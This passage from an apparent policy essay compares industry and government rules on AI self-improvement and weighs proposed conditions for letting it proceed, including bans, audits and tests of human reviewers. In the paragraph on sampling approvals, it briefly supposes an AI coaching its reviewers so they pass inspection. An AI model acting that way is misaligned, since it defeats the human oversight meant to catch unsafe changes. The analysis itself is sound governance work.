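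Companies could abuse such a clause by citing each other's relaxed standards to justify relaxing their own further, so they should have options other than matching a rival. A company that discovers dangerous work elsewhere could first report it to the government and use its best models to strengthen defences.

Liability gives companies a reason to be careful even where no rule covers the case. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident, though the law also caps what they owe. The law could require the same of AI companies for damage their agents cause, such as by breaking into a computer system. Compensation is no help after a global catastrophe, so companies should also pay a penalty when they hide an incident or skip a required test, even if no harm follows. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect the companies' work beforehand.

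### How current rules measure up

Both of the leading companies have policies on self-improvement, and governments have begun to add rules of their own. The table compares five examples.

| Framework | What brings it into play | Who judges | What it requires | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | AI doubles the pace of progress, or Anthropic expects it to | Anthropic, with some outside review | More monitoring, security and testing, but no pause | None |
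| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of self-improvement | OpenAI | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | None |
| EU AI Act | A company puts a very large general-purpose model on the EU market | The company, supervised by the European Commission | Risk assessment, testing, security and incident reports | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
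| California's SB 53 | A large company develops a frontier model | The company, with enforcement by the state | A published safety plan that the company must follow, and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | A company signs it | The company and an outside auditor | Internal controls and a board committee | None |

Anthropic's threshold had its first real test in November. On 2 November the company told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. On 9 November it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it said that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both judgements can be correct, because one is about a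 single model and the other about where the research is heading.

Acting on a forecast is sensible when waiting for proof could mean acting too late. But the consequences are modest. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* ("Anthropic has raised the alarm about AI capable of improving itself") lists wider monitoring, stronger infrastructure and more testing for weaknesses. Anthropic did not have to stop using Claude in research or ask anyone for permission to continue. Its August risk report records that it had also changed the definition of this threshold earlier in the year.

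OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a different scale. It made self-improvement one of three dangers the company tracks, alongside hacking and biological and chemical weapons. A model is rated High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. It is rated Critical if it can do AI research entirely by itself, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months.

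GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is at the High level. The system card, a document describing a new model's tests and safeguards, places the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below High. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for admitting that Astra had reached this level, but doubts that the extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when it mattered most.

Anthropic and OpenAI set different thresholds. A company that improved its models four times as fast as in 2024 would be far beyond Anthropic's threshold but could still be below OpenAI's Critical level. If each company chooses its own threshold, the public cannot easily tell which is closer to losing control. A common definition would make companies easier to compare and make it harder for one to gain an advantage by choosing a lenient threshold.

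The European rules are enforceable, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But they apply most clearly to models that reach the market. A company might never sell a model and only use it to build the next one, so regulators could see the most important system last.

California's law comes closer to the problem because it requires large developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. It also makes companies follow the safety plans they publish, which gives some legal force to voluntary policies. But a company may rewrite its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. The penalty is also small: a $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $16.8 billion according to Mowshowitz's review of the prospectus.

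President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it does little to restrain the company most likely to cause trouble. It could still matter, because companies that have publicly accepted outside auditors may find it embarrassing to turn them away.

None of these five frameworks sets a numerical limit on the risk from self-design, and none requires a company to show that closely directed tools would be inadequate. Amodei proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. The law would fill several gaps, particularly the lack of compulsory stopping points, but its five elements do not include liability.

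### Four sets of conditions for going ahead

People who want stricter rules disagree about which conditions should be met before self-design may proceed. Their proposals range from a ban with two conditions for lifting it to a requirement that companies show outsiders what they are doing.

The strictest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, were among the first to sign.

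Each condition could be tested, but someone would have to specify how. A scientific body could survey researchers who have no financial stake in the answer and require, say, 80% to agree. A deliberative poll or a vote in parliament could measure public support. Enforcement would need an international agreement, because a ban in one country would not bind developers elsewhere. Inspectors would also have to monitor the large data centres where companies train their models.

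The first condition is the weak point, because researchers may be unable to agree that a system is safe before anyone has built something similar, which would make the ban permanent. Supporters can reply that this rightly puts the burden of proof on developers. But the statement forbids an outcome, which a company could approach through a series of improvements that each seemed too small to count. The ban would need a rule about self-design that specifies when developers must stop.

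Bengio has also called for a narrower ban, on fully autonomous self-improvement. It would leave people free to use AI as a research tool, so patients would lose less. But a company could comply by paying someone to approve whatever the AI proposed, so the law would need a way to test whether that person had actually evaluated the proposals.

An inspector could pick 20 of a company's approved changes at random and ask the reviewers to explain what each one does and why they accepted it. If a quarter of all approvals were empty formalities, a sample of 20 would have only about a 0.3% chance of missing them all. The test would become less reliable if an AI learned to coach the reviewers on what to say. Inspectors could also check how often reviewers refuse a proposal and whether the company then drops it. To enforce the ban, inspectors would need the power to enter data centres, read the logs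 and stop a training run.

Dean Ball's conditions are the easiest to check. He would allow weak recursion as long as the largest companies admit outside evaluators and submit to audits. A regulator can easily see whether a company has filed a report or let an auditor in, and can fine one that has not. Financial markets already work this way, but audits have limits. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor had approved misleading accounts.

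Disclosure alone does not stop a company, which could carry on even after an auditor reports that its reviewers no longer understand the changes they approve. Ball would also use the law against strong recursion, so he needs a test similar to Bengio's for distinguishing it from weaker forms. They disagree about how dangerous the present course is, but a government could adopt the audits first and then use their findings to enforce the ban.

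The FAR.AI working group produced the longest list of conditions. Its leader wanted specific and achievable ones, and the members spent two sessions filling their spreadsheet, though Conitzer noticed that all the members were sceptical. They expected that several conditions would have to hold at the same time, so a long list is much harder to satisfy than it looks. If each of ten conditions had an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all ten would be only about 11%.

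Some conditions are also easier to check than others. A government could test computer security by hiring expert teams to attack power stations, hospitals and AI laboratories, and refuse permission until the attacks failed. Nobody yet knows what test result would demonstrate a deep understanding of alignment, and no test of a present model could show that its distant successors would not fill the universe with space probes.

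A regulator could use the conditions it can check to decide when to allow the next small step in human-directed research. The conditions it cannot check are a reason to withhold permission for AI that works without human direction. Conitzer is not satisfied by the easier conditions, because he thinks people do not yet know how to think coherently about such questions.
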